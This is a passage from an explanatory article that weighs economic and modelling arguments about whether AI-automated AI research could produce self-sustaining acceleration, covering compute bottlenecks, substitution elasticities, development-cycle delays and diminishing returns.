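Another method gives a lower answer. Cunningham and colleagues use research from 2023 to estimate that one extra point on the index is worth the same as 15% to 30% more inference. If companies divide their spending sensibly, the effect on research effort is this percentage multiplied by inference's share of research spending. Inference would therefore have to make up about half of research spending to reach the threshold even at 30%, and all of it at 15%. OpenAI's use of inference for coding has grown very quickly,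 but no AI company has published how much of its research spending goes to inference.

In a note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Growth spurts

The loop can also weaken as AI succeeds. Cunningham and colleagues consider a process that needs two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. Rollouts and weight updates in reinforcement learning are a possible example, because the developer has to pay for both. If A1 is the efficiency of weight updates and A2 is the efficiency of rollouts, the overall efficiency A is:

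1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Suppose both start at 1, so A is 0.5. If AI makes rollouts ten times as efficient, A rises to 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91, or 1.82 times its starting value. Even infinitely efficient rollouts would only double A. Amdahl's law applies again, but here the limit also affects future discoveries.

At the start, a 1% gain in rollout efficiency raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. After the tenfold gain, another 1% gain raises overall efficiency by only 0.09%. The feedback weakens by the same proportion, because each new discovery about rollouts now contributes much less to the next model. If the loop through rollouts had a strength of 1.2 at first, its strength would now be about 0.2.

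The result is a growth spurt that ends as the parts AI does not improve come to dominate. If efficiency normally triples every year, the 1.82-fold gain equals about six and a half months of progress at that rate, however quickly it arrives.

Another spurt can follow if AI learns to improve the remaining part. In the example, making weight updates ten times as efficient too would multiply overall efficiency by another 5.5, for a total gain of ten times. A set of narrow tools that covers the whole process could therefore sustain feedback much longer than an excellent tool for one part.

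### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad abilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities have to improve for the loop to work. AI's ability to improve AI could therefore grow at an accelerating rate while its usefulness for most other work grows much more slowly.

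They consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in all abilities, because results in optimisation, programming and much of mathematics are easy to check. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent can quickly test a change to training code, whereas progress in biology may depend on slow and expensive experiments.

Models may also lack the data to become good at practical work, but progress in narrow abilities could help. For example, if an AI agent discovered an algorithm that let models learn from very few examples, a lack of data would matter less in many other fields.

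### Does research need more chips?

AI may eventually do much more of the research than it does today. If AI did all of it, a 1% gain in efficiency would let the same chips run about 1% more AI researchers. The loop strength would then equal the return to research, and any return above 1 would make acceleration self-sustaining.

Chan and colleagues calculate that, at returns of 1.2 to 1.9, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They assume that the return stays constant and no other bottleneck appears.

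Chips for experiments are an obvious candidate for such a bottleneck. A million AI researchers can't all test their ideas if their company has chips for only a few experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how easily research labour can replace computing, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

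The elasticity of substitution between labour and computing measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is well above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. If it is close to zero, extra researchers are useless without extra chips. For example, if research effort depends equally on labour and computing, and a company gets ten times as much labour but no more chips, its research effort rises to 4.6 times its previous level at an elasticity of 2.58 and does not rise at an elasticity of zero.

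Whitfill and Wu found almost exactly these two extremes. The elasticity was 2.58 when they counted the total computing available for research, and −0.10 when they counted how many experiments close to the size of a frontier model the company could run. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Both results come from the same history. Computing became much cheaper compared with salaries, and companies used far more of it per employee, as they would if computing could replace labour. But frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than salaries.

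The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing over time, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant by assumption. Once the analysis adjusts for training compute, only changes in staff numbers are left to explain, so the −0.10 is weak evidence that labour can't replace experiments. The 2.58 is fragile too, because a different measure of computing prices reduced it to 0.89, slightly below 1, in one of Whitfill and Wu's checks.

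If the elasticity is below 1, automated researchers alone can't produce self-sustaining acceleration unless ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have started such acceleration without AI.

### Can efficiency tools replace extra chips?

Narrow accelerators could get around this bottleneck. If a better kernel doubles the speed of every experiment, the company can run twice as many on the same chips. But if the company also uses the kernel to train a larger frontier model, its experiments may have to be larger too.

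Suppose a company has 100 units of computing and uses 10 for its frontier model and 90 for research. It can run nine experiments the size of the frontier model. A kernel that doubles the speed of all this work gives it the equivalent of 20 units for the model and 180 for research. It can then run 18 full-sized experiments if it keeps the frontier model the same size, but still only nine if it doubles the computing that goes into the model.

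Better predictions from small experiments would help more. If researchers could reliably learn the same thing from a run with a thousandth of the computing, they could run a thousand times as many. This would ease the bottleneck only once unless predictions kept improving, so that researchers could use ever smaller experiments relative to the frontier. Agents can help by tuning small models properly, but long extrapolations have failed before, as Kaplan's did.

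Extra efficiency also matters less when the supply of chips is growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. Tools that doubled the work done by each chip would therefore be worth seven months of that growth. A developer whose kernels already run at 61% of peak speed couldn't double the work done by each chip through better kernels alone.

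Some algorithms may be useful only with more training compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that past algorithmic progress helped large models most. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with this formula, in which C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further has no effect until the company has more training compute. Once A reaches 100, a cleverer algorithm would not help, but a faster kernel could, because it gets more calculations out of the same chips.

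This problem may be smaller than the history suggests. Companies that expected more chips every year had good reason to look for algorithms that suit large models. If their supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do.

Cheaper inference adds another loop, because it lets a company run more agents, which can look for further ways to cut the cost of inference or training. This loop could raise the total above the threshold even if the main one falls short. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for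 each 1% increase in speed.

The agents' results come from a single run, and a stronger model might find improvements that these agents missed. Still, the results suggest that halving the price of inference helps little once agents have run out of ideas.

### How long each round takes

Even a strong loop takes time to have an effect. An improvement in AI can't help with the next one until researchers have tested it, built it into a model and put that model to work. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this delay in a model that resembles those for epidemics. Its central quantity is a reproduction number:

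R = χ × a / σ

Whether the gains compound depends on R = χa/σ, where a is how much an improvement in AI could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and development, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. If a/σ is 1.6, R is 0.8 when half of the gain survives and 1.12 when 70% survives. Better testing and integration could therefore matter as much as more capable agents.

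In Burtsev's basic model, adding more researchers or chips speeds up progress but does not change R. The length of the cycle then limits how quickly improvements can grow. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, a small lead can grow to at most 2.25 times its size in a year (1.5²), no matter how many chips the company adds. With three-month cycles, it can grow to about 5.1 times its size (1.5⁴).

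Efficiency tools can therefore shorten the cycle, which extra researchers can't do. But most of the reported gains would shorten it only slightly. Chan and colleagues say a large training run takes three months or more. A 1% saving, like that from AlphaEvolve's kernel for Gemini, would cut less than a day from a 90-day run. A 29% saving, like Cursor's, would cut 26 days, but designing and testing the model would take as long as before. Companies can also improve an existing model with more reinforcement learning, which avoids a new pretraining run.

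Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows why this delay also rules out the most extreme forecasts, in which capability approaches infinity by a particular date. AI would have to complete infinitely many rounds of improvement before that date, so the time for each round would have to shrink towards zero. For example, if the first round takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them fit into four years. But if every round takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year, and capability stays finite.

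Ord's argument is an objection to infinite growth in a finite time, but not to self-sustaining acceleration. Even with rounds of a fixed length, each round could multiply capability by more than the one before, so growth could still be very fast.

### Feedback beyond one company's software

The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues covers only software research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two wider kinds of feedback. Progress in one field can help research in another, for example when better AI designs better chips. AI can also raise economic output, which pays for more research.

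In one simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Real growth would hit some limit first, so this result is best read as a period of very rapid acceleration. Bottlenecks do not prevent this acceleration if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

The simulation's weak point is its assumption that AI already does all software research. In August 2026, Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research work. The simulation shows what could happen after full automation, and narrow tools may or may not help to bring about that automation.

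A small version of the economic loop already exists. When OpenAI cuts the cost of serving its models, it can use the savings to buy more chips, and better models can bring in more customers. Cunningham and colleagues expect economic feedback to be slower than feedback through software. Investors fund much of AI companies' spending, so that spending depends on what investors expect as well as on current revenue.

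In Burtsev's model, companies can also strengthen one another's loops, so a group can pass the threshold even if no member would alone. Suppose three companies each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each gains another 0.2 from the improvements of each of the other two. The group's number is then 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1. Published methods such as Muon do spread between companies, but specialised kernels and secret methods mostly do not. Nobody has measured how much of each company's gain reaches the others.

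### Friction inside the loop

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are already helping to improve themselves, but expects some of each gain to be lost before it contributes to the next. He thinks progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

One of Lambert's reasons is that agents are good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers make many methods work together. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. The failures of separately optimised kernels support his point. But agents can work with several scores at once if researchers design the test well, as Anthropic's agents did when they reduced unsafe behaviour without clearly damaging other skills.

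Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents in parallel. Copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas, and few people could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day. He doubts a company could get 10,000 agents to work productively on one problem.

OpenAI has since reported an example of about that size. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) cites the company's report that roughly 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and exchanged 2.7 million messages. This suggests that a company can organise that many agents, at least in mathematics, where software can check a formal proof. It does not show how much the last 9,000 agents added to what the first 1,000 could have done alone.

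Progress can speed up even as returns diminish. Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, counts AI as recursively self-improving only if each new system can make a comparable further improvement with less work. If a company uses ten times as many agents and makes improvements twice as fast, each improvement takes five times as much agent work. The company could keep up this pace only by adding more and more agents.

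Lambert thinks better software for running and training models will permanently increase the number and size of experiments that researchers can run. He is less confident that AI will discover a new approach as important as reasoning models were. In Burtsev's model, improvements within one approach get harder to find until R falls below 1, and a breakthrough can raise R again. If AI tools only speed up work within existing approaches, they could use up the remaining improvements sooner and end the acceleration earlier.
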